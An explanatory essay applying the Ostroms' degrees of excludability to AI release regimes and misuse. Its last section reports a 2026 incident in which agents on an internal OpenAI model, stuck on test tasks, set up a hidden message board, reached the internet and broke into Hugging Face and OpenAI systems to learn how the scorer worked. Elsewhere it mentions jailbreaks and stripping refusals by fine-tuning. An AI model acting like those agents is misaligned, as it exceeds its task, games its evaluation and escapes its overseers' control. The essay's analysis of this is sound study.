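# Ostrom's degrees of excludability and access to frontier AI models: open weights, APIs, gated releases and misuse

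## Excludability, Ostrom's degrees of it, and how AI models are released

In economics, excludability is how easily the provider of a good can keep people from using it. A cinema can turn away people without tickets, but a town can't keep a streetlight's light from people who paid nothing towards it. Many goods fall in between, and from the 1970s onwards the American political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom of Indiana University argued that excludability comes in degrees. Elinor Ostrom received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2009, chiefly for her work on how fishers, farmers and villagers manage the resources they share.

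Exclusion is now a practical problem for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their day. A developer can keep a new model for its own staff, admit a few approved customers, sell access to anyone who opens an account, or let anyone download the whole model. Public debate tends to sort these choices into open and closed. Excludability suggests a finer ranking, based on how hard it would be for an unwanted user to get access. It is not obvious whether the two categories or the finer ranking better predicts misuse, meaning harmful use of a model by a person. The concepts needed to compare them come from an older debate about what makes something a public good.

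### From two kinds of goods to four

That argument began in 1954 with the economist Paul Samuelson's paper "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". Samuelson distinguished private consumption goods, which people can divide among themselves, from collective consumption goods, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* gives a grain of rice as an example of the first, since Sally cannot eat it once Bob has, and Bruckner's Ninth Symphony as an example of the second, since both can enjoy it.

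Samuelson expected markets to supply too little of the second class, and an example from the encyclopedia shows why. Suppose a radio station costs 150 to set up, and Bob and Sally would each get 100 worth of enjoyment from it. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100 by listening for free. Sally is better off not paying whatever Bob does, because she gets 100 rather than 25 if he pays, and nothing rather than a loss of 50 if he doesn't. The same is true for Bob, so the station isn't built even though both of them want it. If the station can scramble its signal and give decoders only to those who pay, then when Bob is paying, Sally gains 25 by paying too and gets nothing otherwise, so she no longer has a reason to hold back.

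The second version differed from the first in exclusion. The economist Richard Musgrave made exclusion the test in 1959, arguing that a market can work where a seller can turn away people who do not pay. Samuelson's definition had rested only on subtraction, meaning whether one person's use leaves less for others. Later accounts, including Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, often credit Samuelson with both criteria.

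In 1965, the economist James Buchanan proposed a theory of clubs to cover goods between Samuelson's two poles. In his theory, each member's enjoyment of a shared good depends on how many others share it. Each such good therefore has a best membership size, beyond which another person's contribution to the costs no longer makes up for the crowding. Members use the good together and keep outsiders away, as at a country club. Buchanan said little about how they keep outsiders away, and Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020) point out in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* that he simply assumed the means of exclusion were available. He did object, in a chapter called *Which Goods Should Be Public*, that many scholars had read the theory of public goods as a theory of who should organise and supply them.

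In her 2009 Nobel lecture, Elinor Ostrom listed four changes that she and Vincent Ostrom had made to this scheme in a 1977 paper, "Public Goods and Public Choices". They replaced "rivalry of consumption" with "subtractability of use", which is how far one person's use leaves less for others. They let subtractability and excludability "vary from low to high", where earlier writers had treated each as either present or absent. They added a fourth type of good, the common-pool resource, which is subtractable, like private goods, and hard to exclude people from, like public goods. They also renamed club goods "toll goods", because small public bodies as well as private associations provide many of them.

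Ostrom set the result out as a table, with columns for subtractability and rows for the difficulty of excluding potential users, each rated high or low. Common-pool resources, such as groundwater basins, lakes, irrigation systems, fisheries and forests, are high on both. Public goods, such as national defence, the peace and security of a community, knowledge, fire protection and weather forecasts, are hard to keep people out of but low in subtractability. Private goods, such as food, clothing and automobiles, are easy to withhold, and one person's use leaves less for others. Toll goods, such as theatres, private clubs and daycare centres, are easy to withhold and low in subtractability. Because the rows measure the difficulty of exclusion, a good in the "high" row has low excludability.

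### The 1977 paper and the 1990 book

Online encyclopedias commonly simplify this history and get the author, the date and the scale wrong. They say that Samuelson treated excludability as a yes-or-no property, and that Elinor Ostrom, working alone, turned it into a continuous scale from fully excludable to fully non-excludable in 1990.

Ostrom's best-known book, *Governing the Commons* (1990), defines a common-pool resource as one large enough to make it "costly (but not impossible)" to keep people from benefiting. Costs come in degrees, but the definition includes no scale. She credited her 1977 paper with Vincent Ostrom for the change from treating excludability as present or absent to treating it as ranging from low to high. Rayamajhee and Paniagua, citing a later reprint of that paper, likewise report that the Ostroms treated exclusion and joint use as matters of degree. In *Elinor Ostrom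 and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, a collection that also reprints the paper, Cole and McGinnis instead emphasize the new category of common-pool resources, from which, in their summary, exclusion is impossible or very costly.

The idea is a little older than 1977. In *Public Choice Theory*, a paper for a meeting of agricultural economists, Vincent Ostrom (1975) doubted that purely private or purely public goods exist outside a few trivial cases. The one purely public good he mentioned was gravity, an example he took from John Dales. He proposed treating exclusion, subtractability, durability and several other attributes as matters of degree, and arranging goods on a continuum from purely private to purely public. This was fifteen years before *Governing the Commons*, though his continuum ranked goods on a mixture of attributes, and excludability was only one of them. He also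 credited the name "toll goods" to Elinor Ostrom.

The table in the Nobel lecture has only two levels of excludability, high and low. Hess and Ostrom (2001), in *Artifacts, Facilities, And Content*, wrote that both attributes "vary across a range", but they also gave no units. Anyone comparing the excludability of two goods therefore has to supply a measure. The cost of exclusion is the natural candidate, given how Ostrom defined common-pool resources in 1990.

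### Lobsters, lighthouses and car locks

A good's excludability can change over time. Rayamajhee and Paniagua argue that it depends on the technology and institutions of the time, and their clearest example is Maine's lobster fishery. Before 1920, the state owned the grounds off its coast, but licensed lobstermen treated them as their own and kept intruders out by destroying their gear. This was easy because each trap on the sea floor was tied to a buoy, so a lobsterman who found a stranger's buoy could cut the trap loose. Then motorboats let people fish further out and for longer. In southern Maine, where the coastline folds into deep bays, the licence-holders could no longer keep watch over their waters. Along the straighter northern coast, they adjusted their methods a little and went on excluding outsiders. The same technology made exclusion much harder in the south than in the north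 because the coastline was different.

Technology has since made some goods easier to exclude people from and others harder. Anyone with a receiver could listen to analogue radio, but digital broadcasters can lock out people who don't pay, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. File-sharing services such as Napster made recorded music nearly free to obtain, and paid streaming later put a good deal of film and music back behind a subscription.

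The lighthouse is the standard example of a good that nobody can withhold. Samuelson used it in 1955, arguing that the owner has no way to charge because the beam helps every ship in sight. Ronald Coase answered in 1974 with evidence that private parties had helped to supply lighthouses in England and Wales. Rayamajhee and Paniagua explain how this could work, drawing on later research by Candela and Geloso on lightships. A ship has to dock somewhere, so a port can include payment for the light in its docking fee. The port can then turn away ships that don't pay, even though it can't stop them from seeing the light.

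New rules can have a similar effect without new equipment. In the early 1970s the hundred or so fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Over the following decade they worked out a lottery system, which Ostrom described in 1990. Each September the licensed fishers draw lots for named fishing sites. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day from January to May. Whoever has a good site that day will be there early and will notice at once if somebody else is in it. The fishers therefore guard the sites in the course of their normal work, and they have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

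All of these depend on the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that a determined person can get over any fence. A fence makes entry harder and signals that the owner objects, but exclusion also depends on the owner's right to stop trespassers, which courts enforce. Cars are private goods because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. If the government stopped prosecuting car theft, a parked car would be much less excludable, even though the car itself had not changed.

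But Elinor Ostrom also constantly reminded her readers, as Cole and McGinnis stress, to distinguish a resource from the institutions that govern it. If excludability depends on institutions, it is hard to see how it can also be an attribute of the resource. Rayamajhee and Paniagua draw the radical conclusion that a fixed classification of goods as public or private "has no empirical basis" once technology and institutions can change the attributes behind it. A more modest reading, which keeps most of both positions, is that excludability describes a good in a particular setting, with the tools and enforcement available there. It can differ greatly from what the written rules provide.

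Ostrom's own account of nationalised forests supports the modest reading. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India took over forests that villages had long managed, and with them the formal right to keep people out. They could not hire enough foresters to enforce that right, and in some countries paid foresters so little that bribes became a normal part of their income. The ability to exclude people largely disappeared, and forests to which villagers had restricted access became open to everyone in practice.

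### The book, the library and the ideas

Information raises a further difficulty because the word covers several goods with different degrees of excludability. Hess and Ostrom distinguish artifacts, facilities and content. An artifact is a discrete, nameable object that represents one or more ideas, such as a book, article, map or computer file. A facility, such as a library or archive, stores artifacts and makes them available. Content is the ideas, data and knowledge in an artifact.

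A library's copy of a textbook on steam engines involves a facility, an artifact and content, which range from fairly excludable to hardly excludable at all. The library is the facility. It can decide who may use it, how long loans last and whether readers may write in the margins, and it can enforce these rules with guards. The copy is the artifact. Only one reader at a time can take it home, although a digital copy would serve many at once. The content is how a steam engine works, and the library cannot take that knowledge back once a reader has understood it. Copyright does not restrict the use of that knowledge either, since it covers the author's expression and not the underlying ideas, although a patent may protect an invention for a time.

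Hess and Ostrom's own table shows that classifying exclusion as either easy or difficult is coarse for such cases. The table lists libraries, along with irrigation systems, as goods from which it is difficult to exclude people. Yet a few pages later they write that the cost of keeping users out of traditional libraries and archives was not usually extremely high.

### Five rights in a fishery

A person may be free to use a good and still have no say over who else uses it. *Private and Common Property Rights* (Ostrom, 2000) sets out five separable property rights, which Ostrom had worked out with Edella Schlager in 1992.

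- Access is the right to enter an area and enjoy it without taking anything from it. A visitor who canoes across a fishing lake needs only this.
- Withdrawal is the right to take units of the resource, such as the quantity of fish that a quota allots to a boat for the season.
- Management is the right to regulate use and to make improvements. The net fishers of Jambudwip, in India, decide every year where the nets go so that they do not interfere with one another, but they cannot decide who may fish.
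- Exclusion is the right to determine who may enter and who may take. Maine's lobstermen exercised it in practice when they cut intruders' traps.
- Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion. Members of some communal fisheries hold it, and Hess and Ostrom cite Mexico's spiny lobster fishery.

Different people can hold different rights over the same water. The rights are also cumulative, from the "authorized entrant", who has only access, through the "authorized user", who may also withdraw, to the full owner, who has all five. Ostrom thought it too narrow to equate private property with the last right, the right to sell, as many economists have. Transferable fishing quotas are a good example of why. People often call them a form of privatisation, but the holder gets a tradable right to withdraw fish and no say in how the fishery is run or who else may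 join it.

### How developers release AI models

A current AI model is stored mostly as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which is an artifact in Hess and Ostrom's sense. A developer trains the model by using software to adjust the weights repeatedly, drawing on huge collections of text, images and other material, until the model gives useful outputs. Running the model means loading its weights onto suitable computers, giving it an input such as a question, and having the computers calculate an answer. Copying the weights takes nothing away from the original, but running them occupies chips that cannot work on another person's question at the same time.

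Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without asking its developer, although running the largest models requires buying or renting expensive chips. They can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise patient records better, while someone else might do it to stop the model refusing dangerous requests.

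Most people who use a frontier model never have the weights. They reach it through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's question goes to the provider's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The provider can set a rate limit, a cap on how many requests an account may make in a given time, to share out scarce computing power and slow down anyone trying to misuse the model.

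Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful uses. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs that check questions and answers and block some of them. Monitoring means checking traffic for signs of abuse, and account bans shut out the people responsible. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so any copy of the weights includes it. The other safeguards run outside the model on the provider's computers, so a person who runs a copy elsewhere can leave them out.

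Developers make models available in four broad ways, three of which are commonly called "closed". Under internal-only use, only the developer's own staff and systems use the model. In a gated release, the developer gives access only to people or organisations it has approved, typically after asking who they are and what they want the model for. Public API access lets anyone who opens an account use the model, but doesn't give them the weights. The number of people with access to a closed model may range from a few hundred to many millions.

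The fourth way is open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many people call such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because developers often keep back the training data and much of the code. A licence may forbid certain uses. The developer then has a right to exclude but, like those governments with their forests, hardly anyone to enforce it. It can take down its own download page, but it cannot recall copies that others have already made.

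## Placing AI access regimes on the scale and deriving predictions about misuse

AI researchers already rank model releases by how much access they give. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels.

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not even know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was at this level when Google announced it.
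- Gradual or staged release: the developer opens the system in steps and studies the risks in between. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
- Hosted access: people use the model through a website or app, as with ChatGPT, and the developer runs it.
- Cloud or API access: customers' own programs can query the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, while the provider tracks what they do.
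- Downloadable: anyone with permission can copy the weights, but the developer holds back other parts, such as the training data.
- Fully open: the developer publishes everything, including the data and code. More than a thousand researchers built the language model BLOOM this way.

Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice, since a developer can restrict who uses a hosted service, an API or a download. The six levels therefore rank systems mainly by how much the developer hands over, and only loosely by how many people get access. A model that twenty vetted laboratories may download counts as more open than ChatGPT, which almost anyone can use.

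Gating also works much better for a hosted model than for a download. A provider can cut off a hosted model's customer at any time, but it can't see whether a researcher approved to download the weights has passed them to a colleague. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still considers a gated download a useful barrier because it makes sharing harder.

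A model can be free to download and still be hard to use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's release from access to it, which depends on money and equipment, on ease of use, and on whether the model does what a person needs, such as working in their language. They estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $200,000, excluding servers and electricity. But other companies hosted the same model and charged $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). A user could spend a few dollars to use it through a host that might monitor them, or pay far more to run it unobserved. Renting chips fell somewhere in between.

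### Which rights each user holds

The five property rights in Schlager and Ostrom's *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992) show more exactly what changes when a developer hands over the weights. An API customer is an "authorized user", with no say in the rules. The account gives the customer access to the model, and the customer withdraws answers from it. The provider keeps the right of management because it decides which version of the model runs, what the model refuses and how many requests each account may make. It also keeps the rights to exclude customers and to sell or license the model.

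API customers, approved customers of a gated release, and the developer's own staff under internal-only use are all authorized users. The three regimes differ in how many people hold the rights of access and withdrawal and how hard those rights are to get. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model, which gives them a small share of the management right that the provider can revoke.

Somebody who downloads the weights gains full management rights and can decide who uses their copy. In practice they also gain the right of alienation, because they can sell or give away copies even if the licence forbids it. Schlager and Ostrom call rights *de jure* when a government recognises them, and *de facto* when people exercise them without such recognition. A downloader under a restrictive licence has limited rights *de jure* but nearly all of an owner's rights *de facto*.

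The comparison with fisheries fails at one point, because someone who passes on a model keeps their own copy. Lobster fishers in Ascension Bay, Mexico, can sell their plots on the sea floor, but they lose control of the plots they sell. Each transfer of a model adds a person with full control, so the number of such people can grow without any further decision by the developer.

Schlager and Ostrom also describe squatters, who use a resource without any right to it and have no defence if a rights-holder challenges them. A person using a stolen API key is a squatter, and the provider can shut them out by disabling the key. A person who breaks the licence of a downloaded model is equally in the wrong, but the developer cannot disable their copy.

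Public APIs and gated releases are both semi-excludable because the provider can keep out many unwanted users but not all. To do so, it must keep watching traffic, investigating suspicious accounts and banning people who may come back under another name. Stricter filters also block some innocent requests, which, as Solaiman and colleagues note, can drive customers away. The lobstermen of southern Maine gave up exclusion because of the burden of maintaining it. If they had gone on cutting traps, they would have faced a full-scale "lobster war", and they preferred to share the grounds.

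A gated release is more excludable than a public API, because the provider has fewer accounts to watch and knows who holds them. Approved users can still share a login or a screen. Internal-only use is the most excludable of the four regimes, since an outsider has to break in, steal the weights or find a willing employee. Open-weight release is the least excludable. Chip prices and the need for technical skill still stop some people from using published weights, but the developer controls neither.

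### Language models as public, impure and club goods

*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) classifies language models as quasi-public goods, because one model can serve millions of people at once but its owner can still restrict access. It rates five model families for non-excludability from 0 to 1. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each get 0.30, Meta's Llama gets 0.75 and Alibaba's Qwen gets 1.00.

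These ratings match the average of two scores, one for licence and one for price. A proprietary licence scores 0, a restricted one 0.5 and an open one 1. On price, a service with a free tier and paid extras scores 0.6, and a free model scores 1. The three closed families get identical ratings because the calculation leaves out identity checks, filters and account bans. The scale therefore cannot distinguish a well-guarded service from a badly guarded one. It can't test a link with misuse either, because the wider index that the ratings belong to already includes Zhang and Zhang's own judgement of each model's misuse risk.

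Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, prefer the terms "impure public goods" and club goods, because a frontier model cannot run without private goods such as chips and energy. They compare open-weight models to a library where the books are free but the catalogue is so large that readers have to hire a guide to find anything. Similarly, publishing the weights of a large model does not make it equally available to everybody.

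*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is the closest paper to Ostrom's own work. Garrido-Merchán divides the resources behind AI into data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy, and asks how far the people who depend on each resource make its rules. The paper classifies weights available to approved parties as a club good and published weights as open access. Garrido-Merchán is mainly concerned with self-government, and argues that a company that publishes a model but makes every decision about it alone has not created a commons in Ostrom's sense. The classification does not cover misuse.

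Other work also treats openness as a matter of degree, but for different purposes. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives openness a value between 0 and 1 and calculates which value a profit-seeking developer will choose under various rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) propose graded access as policy.

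No published study appears to score AI releases by excludability and then check the scores against recorded misuse. Research on actual misuse tends to cover only open or only closed models. For example, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) traced models that people had altered to remove their refusals, some of which criminals use to run malicious services. All of these models derive from open ones, so the study can't show whether closed models would have served the criminals equally well.

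### From keeping people out to preventing harm

Ostrom's theory does not fill this gap by itself. It predicts free-riding where exclusion is difficult, and overuse where the good is also subtractable, but misuse of AI is a different problem. A fraudster who uses a language model to write convincing letters may pay the full subscription and leave the service no worse for other customers. The victims are the recipients, who may never have used the model.

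This also changes who gains from exclusion. Schlager and Ostrom argue that fishers with a right to exclude have good reason to look after their grounds, because they keep the benefits. An AI company that bans a fraudster loses a subscription and pays for the investigation, while most of the benefit goes to people the fraudster would have cheated. The company may still ban the fraudster out of conscience or fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, but its commercial interest alone would probably lead it to exclude too few people. A provider's power to exclude is therefore a poor guide to misuse, and it is better to ask what an unwanted user has to overcome.

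The exclusion cost, *E*, is the least money, time, skill and risk it takes for someone the provider wants to keep out to put the model to a given harmful use. With a hosted model, *E* might include setting up a false identity, getting round the filters and risking being reported to the police by the provider. With published weights, it might include renting chips and finding a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly aims to make dangerous abilities "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors to reach.

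The attacker has other costs too, which can be called *K*. A fraudster needs victims' addresses and a bank account that the police can't easily trace, and risks prison whichever model wrote the letters. If all these costs are expressed in dollars and *G* is the gain the person expects, then a person attempts the misuse when

*G* > *E* + *K*.

If several equally able models are available, the attacker will choose the one that is easiest to obtain for the purpose, so *E* is the lowest exclusion cost among them:

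*E* = min(*E*₁, *E*₂, …, *E*ₙ).

Search engines and other older tools belong in this comparison if they would do the job equally well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) makes this point with the term "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a release adds to what people can already do.

To illustrate the rule with an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people are considering the same kind of fraud and that *K* is $20,000 for each of them. Their expected gains are spread evenly from nothing to $100,000, so every $1,000 of cost deters ten people. The example compares three ways of releasing the only model good enough for the job.

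| Way of release | *E* | *E* + *K* | People who would try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated release | $60,000 | $80,000 | 200 |
| Public API | $10,000 | $30,000 | 700 |
| Open weights | $1,000 | $21,000 | 790 |

Moving from a gated release to a public API adds 500 attempts, and moving from the API to open weights adds only 90. Sorting these releases into open and closed would group the gated release with the API and hide the larger difference. If another developer published an equally capable model with an *E* of $1,000, attempts would total 790 for all three types of release, because everyone would use that model instead.

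The result depends heavily on the safeguards of the public API. If they were good enough to raise its *E* from $10,000 to $50,000, only 300 people would try through the API. Moving from a gated release to the API would then add 100 attempts, and publishing the weights would add 490, so the open/closed division would account for most of the difference. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how hard it is in practice to get a particular harmful use out of a model that anyone can sign up for.

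### Three predictions

The order prediction is that misuse falls as exclusion cost rises, including among closed models. This follows directly from the rule for attempts, provided that the models are about equally capable and interest the same people. A gated release should then lead to less misuse than a public API, and a carefully guarded API to less than a carelessly guarded one. Finding as much misuse through well-guarded services as through careless ones would count against the prediction. Comparing models of very different ability would be a weak test, because a more capable model also raises the expected gain.

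The threshold prediction is that publishing weights causes a jump in misuse larger than any difference among closed models. The open/closed division is the better guide only if this prediction holds. Both predictions could be true, since misuse could fall steadily as closed models become harder to access and still jump when weights are published. But if a badly guarded hosted service produced as much misuse as a comparable open-weight model, that would be evidence against the threshold prediction.

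The substitute prediction is that restricting one model reduces misuse only until an equally able model is easier to obtain. It follows from taking the lowest *E* among the available models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that restrictions on individual models do little to prevent misuse once abilities have spread.

How long a restriction delays misuse depends partly on how quickly other developers release equally able models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that leading open-weight models match the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months in tests from January to September 2025. The delay also depends on how long attackers take to switch to an equally able model, which the paper leaves open for lack of evidence. If they switch slowly, a restriction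 will keep reducing misuse for a while after such a model appears.

Research on criminals' online forums suggests that attackers also care about quality. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found that talk about AI models built for crime had declined since early 2024. Forum members talked more about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an ordinary model to ignore its refusal training, and later about jailbreaks for open models that they could run offline. Nobody can update an offline copy remotely, so a jailbreak that works on it once will keep working. But the study describes these open models as slower, demanding to run and far less useful than mainstream ones. A model that attackers can easily get is not a substitute if it does the job badly. Forum talk is only indirect evidence, since people may discuss tools they never use and not mention the ones they do.

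### The case for a line at publication

Even if access comes in degrees, publishing a model's weights may still be the step that matters most. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from internal use to full release, but singles out open-weight release because it is irreversible. A provider that discovers people using its hosted model to plan burglaries can raise *E* after release by changing the filters, banning the accounts or withdrawing the model. The developer of a published model can't do this for copies that are already out, and the *E* of those copies will usually fall as chips get cheaper and volunteers write software that makes the model easier to run.

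Publishing a model's weights also lets a skilled person remove its refusals and post the altered version, which others need only download. The altered models that Lin and colleagues traced were on public sites. Methods of bypassing a hosted model's safeguards can spread too, but the provider may notice and block them.

Developers of open-weight models also cannot monitor how people use them, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. This removes much of an attacker's risk of getting caught, which is part of *E*. Comparisons of known incidents will tend to make published weights look safer than they are, because a company can count the accounts it has banned from its own service, but nobody keeps a similar count for private copies.

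These are good reasons to expect a low *E* for published weights, but they don't establish how far *E* drops. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) argues that open weights remove "not only cost but also policy", meaning the provider's rules. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) emphasises that users who no longer pay API fees still have to pay for computing power, engineering and checking the results. Developers can also try to raise *E* before they publish, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers the real-world effectiveness of such measures uncertain, because researchers have shown that further training on harmful examples can disable safeguards.

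### What a single exclusion cost leaves out

A single figure for *E* combines the exclusion of people with the exclusion of uses. A gated release mostly excludes people, because the provider decides who gets access and then gives them considerable freedom. A public API is open to almost anyone and mostly excludes uses, because the model refuses certain requests. A locksmith and a burglar might both get help with a tax return, while the model declines to help either of them open a stranger's front door. Gating does not stop an approved customer who turns dishonest, and *E* for that person may be close to zero. A filter may block the locksmith's legitimate question and let through the burglar's if it sounds innocent enough.

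*E* also depends on the attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the largest open-weight models require so much equipment and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A novice may find a public API with weak safeguards easier to misuse than a large open-weight model, because the API has a chat window and needs no setup. A state intelligence service can buy the chips and hire the engineers, so it could run the published weights privately and at little cost relative to its budget. It might also be able to steal the weights of an internal-only model, which hardly any novice could do. A safeguard that stops most novices may therefore barely slow down a state, and the same releases can rank differently for different attackers.

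## Internal-only models: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on an internal OpenAI model carried out most of a large break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results, with little or no human help. OpenAI had built the model, which it calls Internal Model 1, for research and did not plan to release it. Nobody outside the company had an account to use it or a copy of its weights, so it was at the most excludable end of the scale.

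### What the agents did

The two fullest accounts both appeared on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts. Most were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, and the investigators warn that those agents made mistakes.

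The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use it to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. The test's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the named flaw could not be used to retrieve the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

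Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a place to leave each other messages, and Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Some agents also got onto the internet. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on Internal Model 1. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

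According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging system. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that they also got into four accounts on four other public services. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents worked their way into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of its research computers. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

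Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the automatic scorer worked than to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved any score. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task but joined in anyway, while a few declined. The investigators had to infer all this from the transcripts because they could not run the model.

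### The safeguards OpenAI left off

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards on its public products because it wanted to find out what the models could do, which is a normal reason to remove filters. Wijk and colleagues could use GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack only after OpenAI gave them a version without its hacking filters.

The test also lacked a monitor that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, although OpenAI was already using such monitors on most of its internal coding work. The company later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that running models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it had improved the monitor using what it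 learned from the incident, so the early-warning estimate may be generous. The figures still suggest that the public setup was much safer in this respect than the internal one.

People at OpenAI had also seen early signs. A team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that discovery was. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed, and the agents had a new board within days.

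OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and locked away the weights of Internal Model 1, so its own researchers could no longer use the model. It paused one kind of training on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It also began isolating test machines more strictly, and made monitoring of reasoning compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in that kind of training or in tests. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to stop the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

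### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of being a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

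The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, without the safeguards it gives its public models. It also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims, but OpenAI has acknowledged in its own account that the safeguards were missing.

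The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI has itself said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its August statement, OpenAI says its own security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and stopped it by itself, as the broadcaster KQED reported, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests.

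### Keeping people out and keeping a model in

The break-in was not misuse as defined so far, because no person was using the model to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had told the agents to attack test programs, and the agents attacked a real company instead. Exclusion cost, *E*, concerns people's access to a model, not how hard it is for the model to get out of the place where its developer runs it. Stricter checks on who can use a model do not make it harder for the model to get out.

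OpenAI had built many of its safeguards for its products, so the model with no outside users ran with fewer of them. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but it can also remove the developer's most obvious reason to add filters.

Keeping a model internal does not exclude employees, and a dishonest employee already has the access that an outsider would have to steal. For that person, *E* is mainly the risk that a colleague or a monitor notices the misuse. If the internal version has no filters, *E* for a given harmful use may be lower for this employee than for a paying customer of the public version. Neither of the August accounts describes an employee deliberately misusing a model, so this danger is an inference from who has access. A developer can reduce it by limiting which employees can use a model and recording what they do with it, which amounts to gating inside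 the company.

### Theft of the weights

An outsider who steals the weights of an internal-only model has the same control over it as someone who downloads published weights. The research organisation RAND says the thief gains a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse the model. If the thief posts the weights online, the model moves from the most excludable category to the least excludable, because anyone can then download it.

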